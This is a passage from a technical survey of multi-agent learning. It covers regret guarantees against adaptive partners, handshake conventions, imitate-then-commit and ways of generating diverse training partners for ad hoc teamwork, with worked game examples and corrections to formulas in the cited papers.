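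### Partners with short memories

Arora and colleagues showed that guarantees return if the learner's payoff depends only on its own last few actions. Real partners may forget, but a short memory doesn't ensure that this condition holds. Even a partner that looks back only one round can keep punishing the learner for an older action, because it can see its own last action as well as the learner's.

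Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the partner has two extra actions, M1 and M2, and opens with one of them. In round two, the partner copies the learner's first action if it opened with M1 and does the opposite if it opened with M2. It then repeats its round-two action for the rest of the game, so the learner's first action decides whether the partner cooperates or defects from then on. The learner earns 3 or 4 per round with a cooperating partner and 0 or 1 with a defecting one. If the learner knew the partner's opening in advance, it could earn at least 3 per round. Since it doesn't, the partner can choose the opening that makes the learner's more likely first action the wrong one, which limits the learner to 2.5 per round on average. Under some further assumptions, Liu and colleagues do recover guarantees for partners whose memory fades gradually.

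### Secret handshakes

Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to require that partners pursue their own interests. The partners in the proof fail this requirement if they receive the same payoff as the learner in the N-action game. For example, once the learner has settled on action 3, a partner that keeps playing at random earns 0.1 per round when it could earn 1 by playing 3. Its external regret is 0.9 per round, so it isn't consistent and can't belong to a socially intelligent population.

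Loftin and colleagues (2023) explain why requiring social intelligence still isn't enough. Any socially intelligent population can be modified so that its members first play an arbitrary sequence of moves, called a handshake, and then cooperate as before. If the other player gets the handshake wrong, they switch to some consistent learning rule for the rest of the interaction. The modified population is also socially intelligent, as long as the handshake is short compared with the whole interaction. An outsider that doesn't know the handshake has to guess it, and with two actions and ten rounds, its chance of guessing right is 1 in 1,024.

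The harm from a failed handshake depends on the game. In the A/B game, it is small. The newcomer can play A every round, and a consistent partner will eventually switch to A because anything else would give it a large regret. The harm can be much greater in the 2024 model, where each agent has private preferences and uses the handshake to reveal them. An outsider that fails the handshake may never learn its partner's preferences.

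A designer could try to learn the handshake from recordings of members meeting each other. If it is always the same sequence, one recording is enough. Loftin and colleagues consider a harder case in their 2024 paper, in which the right move can depend on everything both players have done so far. With N actions and k steps, there are N²ᵏ possible opening histories, because each step has N² combinations of moves. Suppose that they are all equally likely and that the recordings contain M different ones. The system then meets an unrecorded history with probability 1 − M/N²ᵏ. In that case, it has to guess k moves and gets at least one wrong with probability 1 − 1/Nᵏ. Multiplying the two gives the chance of failure. To keep this at or below δ, now the permitted failure probability, the designer needs

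M ≥ N²ᵏ × (1 − δ/(1 − 1/Nᵏ))

For two actions and a 10% chance of failure, this gives:

| Length of handshake | Possible histories | Different histories needed |
|---|---|---|
| **3 steps** | 64 | 57 |
| **5 steps** | 1,024 | 919 |
| **10 steps** | 1,048,576 | 943,616 |

Recordings will often repeat a history, so collecting 943,616 different ones would take about 2.4 million recordings.

The number of different histories needed grows in proportion to N²ᵏ, as the paper's theorem states. The last line of the proof has N³ᵏ, which cannot be right because only N²ᵏ histories exist. The paper's formula also divides by N − 1 where it should divide by Nᵏ − 1. Without that correction, the formula would give about 965 million histories for the ten-step example.

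The paper also claims that even in a socially intelligent population, a failed handshake can make the partner lose everything. This claim is less secure because the proof calculates altruistic regret from the preferences that the system wrongly attributes to its partner, not from the partner's real ones. The paper also shows that a system needs far fewer recordings under added assumptions about how early the members reach a good outcome.

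### How far these partners resemble real ones

The 2022 proof uses partners designed around the learner's algorithm, which calculate when it is about to give up on an option. A driver at a junction doesn't know a vehicle's algorithm and won't make that calculation. A hostile competitor might come closer, since it could buy the same vehicle and measure how long it keeps trying an option. But even a partner that isn't hostile can cause trouble, as fictitious play does when it misleads every learner whose trials are too short. A colleague with long-standing habits could do the same.

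The constructed partners are also strangely abrupt. The partner designed for explorers may ignore a learner that holds an action for 5,000 rounds and join one that holds it for 5,001. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows how much difficulty this kind of behaviour causes in games where the situation changes from step to step, as traffic does, and the opponent sees the learner's policy before responding. If the opponent remembers every earlier policy, the learner's regret can grow in proportion to the number of games played. Even if the opponent reacts only to the current policy, and always by the same rule, regret can grow with the number of policies the learner could choose. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies that don't randomise. Efficient learning becomes possible again under certain assumptions, including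 that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies. Most people probably do so most of the time, but an exception is a driver who is fine with a two-second gap and furious at a one-second gap.

Short handshakes seem realistic. Drivers and colleagues use arbitrary signals, but a population is unlikely to have a million equally common openings with no pattern among them. The burden in the table's first row is therefore more plausible than the one in its last row.

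### Assuming that partners adapt rationally

A designer could give the system a prior, which is a probability for each strategy the partner might follow, and let the system update these probabilities as it plays. The prior has to give some probability to the partner's actual strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that this requirement becomes circular if the partner is also learning, because the partner's strategy then depends on its own beliefs about the system, which in turn have to cover the system's prior.

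They suggest assuming instead that the partner adapts only when it has a reason to. In one version, which they call computational rationality, the partner chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs about the learner, and if several are equally good, it uses the simplest. A partner that is certain the learner will always play A would therefore not use the grim trigger, because always playing X earns just as much and is simpler than threatening to switch to Z. If the partner thinks A and B are equally likely, adapting is worth the extra complexity. But if it shares the payoffs in the table, it would respond to B with Y, which gives it 2, rather than Z, which gives it 1.

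The other version limits how deeply the partner reasons. Level-0 strategies don't adapt at all. A level-1 partner responds as well as it can to a mixture of level-0 strategies, a level-2 partner to a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Assuming a maximum level still allows quite complex adaptation, but it may exclude strategies that make sense only against a learner nobody expects to meet.

Loftin and Oliehoek left the algorithms for such partners to future work. Their simplicity rule would also weaken the handshake argument. A member that is sure it will meet only other members gains nothing by preparing for a wrong handshake, because it will never see one, but a member that expects outsiders who might harm it may still benefit from checking.

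## Strategies with proven guarantees and the assumptions they need

A learning algorithm can come with a guarantee if its designer assumes something about the partner, and the guarantee depends on that assumption. The strongest assumption is that the partner never changes how it chooses its actions. Weaker assumptions let the partner adapt, as long as it forgets old moves, shares a convention with the system, or belongs to a population that the designer has recorded.

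### Partners with a fixed rule or a short memory

The criteria that Powers and Shoham proposed in 2004 ask three things of a learning algorithm:

- *Targeted optimality*: with any partner from a class that the designer chooses, its average payoff is at most ε below that of the best response.
- *Compatibility*: with a copy of itself, its average payoff is at most ε below the lowest it would get in any Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium.
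- *Safety*: with anybody else, its average payoff is at most ε below its *security value*, which is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the other player does.

The algorithm must achieve each of these with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of rounds that grows at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

These guarantees differ a lot in the A/B game, where matching on A pays 2 and matching on B pays 1. Two copies of the algorithm are guaranteed nearly 2 each per round. With a partner outside the chosen class, the algorithm is guaranteed only about 2/3, which any player can secure on average by choosing A with probability 1/3 and B otherwise.

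Powers and Shoham built an algorithm that meets the criteria for *stationary* partners, which draw their action from the same distribution in every round. It opens with a "bully" strategy, the fixed strategy that earns it the most if the partner responds as well as it can. In Chicken, the bully dares every round and earns 4, because the partner's best response is to yield. When two copies meet, both dare and earn 0. A copy whose bullying earns too little switches, with some probability in each round, to a near-best response to what it has seen. Eventually one copy yields, and the pair reaches an equilibrium in which one earns 4 and the other earns 1.

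After this opening period, the algorithm compares the partner's early actions with its recent ones. If their frequencies are similar, it treats the partner as stationary and plays a best response from then on. Otherwise, it keeps bullying if bullying has worked, and responds to the partner's recent actions if it hasn't. Whenever its average payoff falls below the security value, it temporarily switches to the strategy that guarantees this value.

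The number of rounds the algorithm needs is proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, ε is the tolerance, and δ is the failure probability. Halving the tolerance takes eight times as many rounds, and halving the failure probability takes twice as many. Powers and Shoham left out the proof because of its length, but they tested the algorithm in a tournament of eleven strategies over a wide range of games, with 200,000 rounds per match. In the last 20,000 rounds, it earned the highest average payoff against every opponent except itself. The pure bully earned more against it, because the algorithm always gives way to a bully. The first criterion requires this, since yielding is the best response to a partner that always dares.

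*Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) extended the criteria to partners who adapt but remember only a limited number of rounds. Loftin and Oliehoek describe these as partners whose behaviour depends only on the learner's last few actions. The learner can therefore risk experimenting, because the partner soon forgets the learner's mistakes.

Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, designed another algorithm for partners with bounded memory. When it plays with copies of itself, it is designed only to converge to an equilibrium, which in the A/B game could be (B,B). They acknowledge that compatibility is the stricter requirement. They knew of only one algorithm, by Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), that combined compatibility with safety and near-best responses to partners with bounded memory in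 every repeated game.

The usual way to model a partner with bounded memory is to estimate what it does after each possible recent history. With two actions per player, there are over a million possible histories of ten rounds. Chakraborty, Agmon and Stone (2013) reduced the number of cases by describing the recent past with a few features. For example, if a partner's actions depend only on how often the learner cooperated in the last ten rounds, the learner has to distinguish only 11 cases. However, the designer has to supply the list of candidate features, which requires knowing roughly what partners pay attention to.

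### Partners who respond within a trial

The *strategic experts algorithm*, which de Farias and Megiddo published in 2003, chooses from any list of strategies that the designer provides. Most of the time it follows the strategy with the best average payoff so far, and occasionally it tries another. Its trials get longer as the game goes on. The algorithm assumes that the partner is flexible, so a trial of some fixed length is enough to judge a strategy. It does not require the partner to forget after a set number of rounds.

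Longer trials matter even with a partner as simple as tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1, suppose the learner tries each option just after it has been playing the other one. The trials give these averages:

| Length of trial | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **1 round** | 0 | 3 |
| **2 rounds** | 1 | 2 |
| **4 rounds** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
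| **10 rounds** | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| **Long run** | 2 | 1 |

A learner that compares trials of fewer than four rounds rates defection above cooperation. With longer trials, it learns that cooperation is better, which a learner that only minimises external regret never does.

Loftin and Oliehoek report that the algorithm has no adaptive regret with flexible partners, so in the long run it does at least as well as the best option on the list. This guarantee is of little use if the list has no good options, and it sets no limit on how long the long run is. A partner can count as flexible even if the error of a trial shrinks slowly, at a rate of c/sʳ after s rounds. With c = 1, getting the error down to 0.1 takes 100 rounds if r is 1/2, but nearly 10,000 if r is just above the permitted minimum of 1/4. Trying ten options once each could then take close to 100,000 rounds, which might be practical for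 two programs but not for a person and an assistant.

The assumption also excludes fictitious play, so a designer who expects to meet other learning agents needs a different starting point.

### Partners who share a convention

Loftin and colleagues (2023) construct an agent that cooperates with others who follow the same convention and falls back on a safe learning rule with everyone else. The convention specifies one Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium for each game the agents might play. The agent plays its part of that equilibrium until its total regret reaches a threshold, then switches to the learning rule for the rest of the interaction.

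It tracks regret because a convention can involve random moves. If the convention has the partner play A 70% of the time and B otherwise, even three Bs in a row are only weak evidence that the partner isn't following it. But the convention is an equilibrium, so each agent's strategy is a best response to the other's, and neither agent should build up much regret while both follow it. If an agent's regret keeps growing, its partner is probably doing something else.

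The simpler version of this *fallback strategy* measures regret against fictitious play and also switches to fictitious play. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it tolerates a loss per round of

ε₀ = 2 × √((2/T) × ln(4/δ))

where T is the number of rounds and δ is the failure probability. The agent switches once its total regret reaches ε₀T. If both agents follow the convention, the probability that either ever switches is at most δ, so they nearly always keep cooperating. With any other partner, the agent's regret can overshoot the threshold by at most 1, because no single round can add more than that. After the switch, the agent does exactly what fictitious play would do, so its regret stops growing. Its final regret is therefore at most ε₀ + 1/T per round.

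With a failure probability of 5%, the tolerance is very large for short interactions, which can allow agents to lose reward. Suppose two robots earn 1 if they swerve to the same side and 0 if they don't, but one robot's convention is left and the other's is right.

| Rounds | Tolerance per round | Rounds lost by the two robots |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 0.59 | 100 |
| **1,000** | 0.19 | about 380 |
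| **10,000** | 0.06 | about 1,190 |

In the 1,000-round case, each robot keeps to its own side for 188 rounds before its regret reaches the threshold. Both then switch to fictitious play, and each moves to the side the other has left. After another 188 rounds, each has seen the other choose both sides equally often, and a random choice lets them match. In the 100-round case, they never match, but both stay within the tolerance.

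The threshold causes most of this loss, and these robots don't need one because their conventions involve no random moves. If each had switched after the first wrong move, they would have lost about four rounds on average. A designer who can choose the convention should therefore prefer one without randomness. However, a robot that switches after one wrong move would also switch after an accidental one. Loftin and colleagues leave open how much noise this kind of cooperation can withstand.

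The second version guarantees low external regret, even with a partner that tries to mislead the agent. It falls back on *multiplicative weights*, a rule that makes an action more likely the better it would have done so far. The paper's formulas need correcting before anyone implements this version. As printed, the rule makes actions that would have done well less likely, and its learning rate is the square root of a negative number whenever there are more rounds than actions. The printed tolerance also has a term that should be √(ln(1/δ)/(2T)) but is larger by a factor of T. For 1,000 rounds, this would make the tolerance about 39, although the scale runs only from 0 to 1. Correcting these errors and adding a small allowance, omitted from the proof, for the number of actions gives a tolerance of about 0.15 for two actions and 1,000 rounds.

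The agent doesn't learn any new conventions in either version. With an outsider, it responds sensibly to what it sees, which protects it from large regret but may lead to a poor equilibrium. The construction still proves that socially intelligent agents can exist, and designers can use it to build some to train or test against.

### Partners whom the designer has recorded

A designer who doesn't know the local convention may have recordings of people or agents who do. Imitating a member of the population throughout the interaction would take far too many recordings, but Loftin and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that a short imitation can be enough if the population is socially intelligent. They call their strategy *imitate-then-commit*:

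1. From the recordings, estimate how members with the system's own preferences act after each opening history.
2. Act the same way for the first m rounds.
3. Use the record of those m rounds to choose a strategy.
4. Follow that strategy for all the remaining rounds, whatever the partner does.

In the third step, the system groups the m rounds by the partner's action. It picks one group at random, with larger groups more likely, and commits to playing its own actions at the frequencies they had in that group. Because the partner is consistent, it should learn over a long interaction to respond well to this fixed strategy. The partner's best response to those frequencies gives it at least as high a payoff as the action it took in that group. Averaged over the random choice of group, its payoff from best responding is therefore at least as high as the payoff it received during the imitation,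 which was already good because members of the population do well with one another.

During the commitment phase, the system doesn't need to work out what the partner wants, because the partner finds its own best response. Loftin and colleagues describe this as coercing the partner, though into an outcome that is good for it.

In Chicken, the method can leave a partner with the worse role for an entire interaction. Suppose members of the population take turns daring, so each averages 2.5 per round. In half of the imitated rounds, the system dares and the partner yields, and in the other half they switch roles. The system therefore tosses a coin and commits to always daring or always yielding. A partner that responds well then earns 1 per round if the system dares and 4 if it yields. The partner still averages 2.5 over many interactions, but within each one, a single toss has replaced taking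 turns. A person who has to yield every round may object to this, even though the average is unchanged.

The theorem limits the expected altruistic regret per round, which is how far the partner falls below its worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium. (The paper's definition uses the total over all rounds, but the bound is for the average.) It assumes that the population is consistent over all T rounds and compatible within the first m. With δ and ε as before, the bound is

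2δ + D + (3 − 2m/T) × ε

where D is the risk that comes from having limited data. With N actions, J types and K recorded interactions,

D = N²ᵐ⁺² × J × m² × ln(K)/K

capped at m. The middle of the proof has a gap, though. It assumes that the partner responds well during the commitment phase, but consistency concerns the partner's regret over the whole interaction. A partner that takes turns in Chicken earns 2.5 per round during the imitation, when daring every time would have earned it only 2. Its regret is then negative, and it can respond badly for some time afterwards and still be consistent. Allowing for this gives a safer bound of

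2δ + D + 2ε + m/T

The extra term is small if imitation takes up a small share of the interaction. For example, it is 0.01 if 100 of 10,000 rounds are imitation.

The data term is a much bigger problem. With two actions, two types and three rounds of imitation, D is 4,608 × ln(K)/K, which falls to 0.05 only after about 1.3 million recorded interactions. Four rounds require about 10.6 million interactions, and ten require about 450 billion.

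Three rounds are also unlikely to be enough, because the population has to be compatible by the end of the imitation. If members receive a payoff of 0 during a three-round handshake and the full payoff of 1 in every later round, their average reaches 0.9 only after 30 rounds. For 30 rounds of imitation, the formula gives about 10²⁵ recordings. That many would be sufficient, but may be far more than necessary, because the formula covers every possible history. Imitating a population whose members nearly always open in the same few ways would take much less data, but proving that a particular population behaves this way would require a further assumption.

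The recordings also need a label for each member's type, which the system uses to choose which members to imitate. Labeling may be easy for software agents whose owners write down the agents' objectives, but for people it again requires getting them to describe their preferences, which is difficult.

### Partners whose memory fades

Liu and colleagues change the measure of regret and then ask what the partner must be like for a learner to keep it small. Their *repeated policy regret* is the difference between what the learner earned and what it could have earned with the best alternative strategy, given how the partner would have reacted. The alternative can respond to the history and change over time, so it is a more demanding benchmark than a fixed action.

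A prisoner's dilemma illustrates the advantage. Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, and mutual defection gives each 0.2. If one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players minimise external regret, they end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each per round, although each has an external regret of 0.4 per round.

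Repeated policy regret accounts for retaliation. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates earns 1 and then 0, for a total of 1, while cooperating twice would have earned 1.2. Defecting increases the player's total only in the last round, when the partner cannot respond. The most a player could have gained by defecting is therefore 0.4 over the whole game, or 0.004 per round in a 100-round game. Tit-for-tat is an excellent strategy by this measure, which matches most people's intuition better than a standard under which players should always defect.

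Liu and colleagues prove that no learner can keep this regret small without two restrictions. First, the total change in the alternative course of play must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. For instance, it could change by a total of 100 over 10,000 rounds. Second, neither the alternative nor the partner may have perfect recall. Their algorithms rely on a precise form of the second restriction, in which the influence of old moves fades exponentially. If two histories end with the same L rounds, the probability of any action after one must be at least 1 − γᴸ⁺¹ times its probability after the other, for some constant γ below 1.

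Liu and colleagues give three algorithms, each of which deals with the problem that the learner's payoff depends on its past strategies as well as its present one. The first divides the game into blocks and starts afresh in each one. In every round, it picks the strategy that would have done best so far in the block, after adding random noise. Finding this strategy is a hard optimisation problem, and they assume a tool that solves it. Even then, if the permitted change stays the same, the main part of the average regret is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds.

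The second algorithm is practical to compute because it considers only what the learner would gain by changing its strategy in a single round and keeping the rest the same. It makes a small improvement after each round. Liu and colleagues tested it in Stag Hunt, where two players who both hunt stag earn 1 each and two who both hunt hare earn 0.5. They report that, over 10,000 runs started from random strategies, the pair converged more often to hunting stag. Both players used the algorithm, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would perform with an unfamiliar partner.

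The third treats the last few rounds as the current situation in a larger game and learns how often each situation and action should occur. It targets the full regret without the assumed tool, but it also requires the partner's strategy to change slowly. The number of rounds needed to reach an average regret of ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the regret takes about 16 times as many rounds.

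The memory condition is much stricter than it looks. The proofs for the first two algorithms require γ to be at most 1/8 when there are two players. Since the condition also applies to histories with no recent rounds in common, it limits how much the partner can react to anything. With two actions, a partner that cooperates 53% of the time after the most favourable history must still cooperate about 47% of the time after the least favourable one. Tit-for-tat goes from 100% to 0% after one defection, so these two proofs exclude it both as a partner and as a strategy the learner could adopt, even though it motivates the new measure.

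The third algorithm is less restrictive. It requires the partner to have a bounded memory and always to play each action with at least some minimum probability. Exact tit-for-tat still doesn't meet this requirement, but a version that makes a random move 5% of the time does. This seems a much better description of a real partner, who will sometimes make mistakes or forgive.

After each round, all three algorithms also need the partner's whole strategy, including how likely it would have been to take each action after histories that never occurred. A system normally lacks this information. A developer can look it up for a simulated partner, but a vehicle can only observe what the other driver did.

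### What each guarantee requires

| Strategy | Assumption about the partner | Promise | Practical obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Powers and Shoham's 2004 algorithm** | Draws its action from the same distribution every round | Near-best response, an efficient equilibrium with copies of itself, and the security value with anyone else | Promises little with partners who learn |
| **Algorithms for bounded memory** | Responds only to the last few rounds | Near-best response, and the security value with anyone else | The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of memory |
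| **Strategic experts** | Responds within a trial of fixed length, whatever happened before | Long-run average as high as that of the best option on a list | No deadline, and the assumption excludes fictitious play |
| **Fallback strategy** | Follows the same convention | Cooperation with high probability, and low regret with anyone else | The designer must know the convention, and the tolerance is large in short interactions |
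| **Imitate-then-commit** | Comes from a recorded population that is consistent and cooperates well early on | Expected payoff for the partner close to its worst efficient equilibrium | May need millions of recordings that state each member's type |
| **Repeated policy regret** | Has a fading or bounded memory and, for the third algorithm, changes slowly | Average payoff close to that of the best slowly changing alternative, or a weaker single-round version of this | The learner must see the partner's whole strategy |

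## Generating training partners

A designer who has no recordings of the target population and doesn't know its conventions can generate simulated partners and train a policy to cooperate with them. The policy's performance with real partners isn't guaranteed and depends on whether the simulated partners called for responses similar to those real partners call for.

### The training loop

The full procedure has five steps:

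1. Create a set of simulated partners.
2. Remove those that are incompetent or duplicate another partner.
3. Train one policy to score as high as possible on average with the rest.
4. Look for new partners with which this policy does badly.
5. Add them to the set and train again.

The designer checks a partner's competence by training a best response to it and requiring the pair to reach a minimum score. To find duplicates, the designer tries each partner with the best responses to the others. If the same response works equally well with two partners, the agent learns little more from training with both than with one.

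Suppose the A/B game lasts ten rounds, and the set contains one partner that always plays A and one that always plays B. The best policy for this set plays A first and then copies its partner's last move, which earns 20 with the A partner and 9 with the B partner. But it earns nothing with a partner that opens with B and then copies the policy's last move, because the two swap actions every round. If the designer adds this partner and trains again, the best policy plays A twice before it starts copying. This earns 18 with the new partner, but 8 instead of 9 with the one that always plays B.

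The policy needs memory to do this. Wang and colleagues give their agent the interaction history so that it can tell partners apart. They point out that most earlier methods stop after the third step, so the agent does poorly with partners that behave very differently from those in the fixed set.

### Saving partners at different skill levels

The simplest way to create partners is to run self-play many times and save copies of the agents along the way. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call this *fictitious co-play* in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately for a billion steps each, saving a copy every ten million steps. They kept three copies of each agent: the untrained one, the finished one, and the one whose score was closest to half the finished agent's. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn from these 96 copies, which no longer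 learned.

The weaker copies give the agent practice with partners who are slow or make mistakes. A designer who knows how skilled the population is can choose copies to match. For example, *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) assumes that people have at least basic skill and uses copies that reach 35%, 70% and 100% of the best copy's reward.

Fictitious co-play relies on chance to produce different conventions. If a convention appears in only one training run in 50, a set of 32 runs will miss it about half the time.

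### Rewarding partners for being different

Designers can instead reward the partners for differing from one another. *Maximum entropy population-based training* (MEP) adds a bonus that grows as the average of the partners' policies becomes harder to predict, as Kang, Lee and colleagues explain in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026). If half the partners always turn left in a corridor and half always turn right, the average policy turns each way with equal probability, which earns the highest bonus. However, identical partners that each choose left or right with equal probability would earn the same bonus.

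*Trajectory diversity* rewards partners for taking different paths through the task. This can produce partners that act differently but need the same response from the agent. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which two agents must meet at one of two landmarks. Several partners may take different routes to landmark A, but an agent trained with them learns only to go to A, so it fails with a partner that goes to B.

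Their own measure, *best-response diversity*, compares scores instead of paths. Let Cᵢⱼ be the score that partner i reaches with the best response to partner j. The objective is

Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + α × Σᵢ≠ⱼ [(Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ)]

where α is a positive weight, which the 2022 paper sets to 1. The sum on the left rewards partners that do well with their own best responses. The sum on the right rewards them for doing worse with the best responses to other partners.

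Suppose one partner always plays A and the other always plays B in a single round of the A/B game. They score 2 and 1 with their own best responses, and 0 with each other's. The left sum is 3 and the right sum is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the objective is 9. Two partners that both always play A have a left sum of 4, but each scores the same with either response, so the right sum is 0 and the objective is 4. The objective is therefore higher for the set that covers both conventions, even though one of them scores lower.

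Rahman and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks. In two of them, sets of partners with higher best-response diversity tended to produce agents that did better with unfamiliar partners (correlations of 0.77 and 0.80). In the third, a cooking task, the generated partners all finished the dish efficiently, in 17 to 20 steps, so the agent was unprepared for partners that could do only part of the job. Less efficient partners from other methods prepared it better. A designer who expects unskilled partners can add weaker copies of the generated partners, as in fictitious co-play.

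### Covering every best response

Best-response diversity can also leave out a convention that matters. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, give an example in which two agents each walk to a corner of a grid. Their shared score depends on which corners they reach:

| | Partner goes to A | Partner goes to B | Partner goes to C | Partner goes to D |
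|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes to A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Agent goes to B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Agent goes to C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **Agent goes to D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose the designer wants four partners. The ideal set has one for each corner and scores 36 + 120α on the objective, but a set with two A partners and two B partners scores 40 + 160α, which is higher whatever the value of α. The second set scores higher because A and B give higher rewards than C and D, and because they are completely incompatible with each other, whereas C is partly compatible with both. An agent that trains only with A and B partners may never learn to follow a partner to C, so it earns 6 there instead of 8.

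Rahman, Cui and Stone define a *coverage set* as a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. It is a *minimum coverage set* if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. In this example, the four policies of going to A, B, C and D form a minimum coverage set. A good set of training partners should make the agent learn every policy in the minimum coverage set.

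Their algorithm maximises the partners' total score with their own best responses, subject to two constraints. Each partner must score higher with its own best response than with any other response in the set, and each response must score higher with its own partner than with any other partner, both by at least a small margin. The set with duplicates breaks these constraints because both A partners score 10 with either A response. The set with all four corners satisfies them easily, since its matching scores are 10 or 8 and none of its other scores exceeds 6. The algorithm raises the weight on each constraint while the partners violate it and lowers the weight once they satisfy it, instead of using one fixed α.

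They compared this algorithm with best-response diversity and a similar method in four tasks. The algorithm found every necessary response in three tasks and four or five out of six in the other. The resulting agents did better with unfamiliar partners in three tasks and about equally well in one where agents with mismatched conventions always earn nothing. However, they set the number of partners to the number of responses each task needed, which a designer will usually not know.

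### Partners that sabotage strangers

An objective that rewards low scores with strangers can produce partners that recognise a stranger and then ruin the task on purpose. Wang and colleagues study this in a five-round game where each player chooses H, T or S. Matching on H or T earns 1, and choosing one of each earns 0. If either player chooses S, both lose 1 and the game ends.

Suppose the current agent always plays T. An honest partner always plays H. A saboteur plays H until it sees a T, then plays S. Cooperative regret, the best response's score minus the agent's, treats them very differently depending on where the measurement starts:

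| | Honest partner | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| **Best response's score from the start** | 5 | 5 |
| **Agent's score from the start** | 0 | −1 |
| **Regret from the start** | 5 | 6 |
| **Best response's score after one mismatch** | 4 | −1 |
| **Regret after one mismatch** | 4 | 0 |

An objective that measures regret only from the start favors the saboteur. Requiring a minimum score with the best response doesn't exclude it, since the saboteur also reaches 5 with a player that never plays T. But an agent can learn very little from the saboteur, because after one wrong move every action has the same bad result.

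Wang and colleagues therefore also measure regret from mid-game situations. They collect situations that the partner reaches with the agent and situations that it reaches with its best response, and average the regret over both. They add a bonus for how much reward the best response could still get from each kind of situation. To do this, the agent and the partner can play together until a random moment, when the best response takes over from the agent. A partner that has already ruined the task by then loses its bonus, because the best response can no longer get the reward.

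A small bonus may not prevent sabotage. In the example above, if all situations of a kind count equally, the saboteur still scores higher than the honest partner unless the weight on the best response's earnings in the agent's own games exceeds 0.8. Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the partners' competence that rises with these weights, but this limit applies to an average over situations, so a partner could still sabotage the game in a rare one.

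In their experiment, the method produced a partner that almost never chose S in any of the 341 situations where the game could continue. When they rewarded regret only from the start, the partner was almost certain to choose S in over a third of those situations.

In one of their games, Rahman, Cui and Stone used a cruder remedy and hid the other player's actions from each partner. This prevents a partner from singling out strangers, but also from adapting to anyone. They also argue against excluding saboteurs in general, because real partners might behave this way. Wang and colleagues give an example that could occur without bad intent: a kitchen robot that stops for the rest of the session when somebody comes too close. A designer who knows that the population includes such robots should train with a few of them, even though the objective would normally remove them.

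### Generating partners the agent fails with

Wang and colleagues use this objective in ROTATE. In each round, ROTATE freezes the agent and trains a new partner, together with that partner's best response, to maximise the agent's regret. It adds the partner to a collection, then trains the agent with partners drawn at random from that collection. Keeping the old partners stops the agent from forgetting how to work with them.

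The agent doesn't train only with the partners it finds hardest, because it would stop improving if it concentrated on conventions that no single policy can satisfy.

The 2025 paper compares ROTATE with six other methods on a foraging task and five kitchens from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together. All methods used the same number of training steps. Wang and colleagues trained each agent six times and tested it for 64 games with each of 9 to 13 competent, unfamiliar partners. ROTATE had the highest average score, relative to the best response, in five of the six tasks. A method that generates the worst possible partners did better in the sixth, a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone, so practising with useless partners is good preparation. The same method was the worst of the six alternatives in the two tasks where the cooks or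 foragers depend on each other.

Wang and colleagues also tried different weights for competence. Training scores were highest with the most competent partners, but intermediate weights produced the agents that did best with unfamiliar partners.

### Sampling partners from a model

A designer who has records of some partners' behaviour can train a model to generate more partners. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a model that summarises a partner's strategy as a short list of numbers and learns to reproduce the partner's behaviour from that list. Choosing new numbers gives new partners. The records can come from simulated partners, people or both.

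The generated partners can fill gaps between the recorded ones. In one kitchen, an agent that trained with a model of an MEP population scored 88 with people, compared with 64 for one that trained directly with the MEP population. But the model may not produce conventions that the records lack. In a kitchen where tomatoes were available, one source population never used them, and the model didn't learn to use them either. The agent that trained with this model did poorly with people, although somewhat better than one that trained with the source population.

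The best results came from using records of human behavior to decide which partners to generate. These records help even when there are far too few for the imitate-then-commit guarantee to hold, because the designer can combine them with simulated partners.

### Changing the environment instead

Training in many environments can replace training with many partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, train an agent by self-play across a wide range of generated environments. A habit such as always walking clockwise around the counter is useless in a kitchen without that counter, so the agent has to learn more general rules, such as keeping out of the other cook's way. They report that it cooperates with new partners in new environments, including people, and conclude that self-play isn't necessarily a poor way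 to prepare for strangers. (Other methods stop self-play from settling on arbitrary conventions by using the task's symmetries.)

Kang and colleagues use *state blocking* to create different training partners without needing a program that generates suitable environments. Their method leaves the environment unchanged but penalises the simulated partners for going near a chosen situation. For example, a cook that loses points near one side of the counter learns to use the other side. Changing the blocked situation produces a different partner.

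One policy plays all these partners because it receives the blocked situation as an input. The agent gets no penalty and doesn't receive this input. It trains with copies of itself half the time and with blocked partners the other half.

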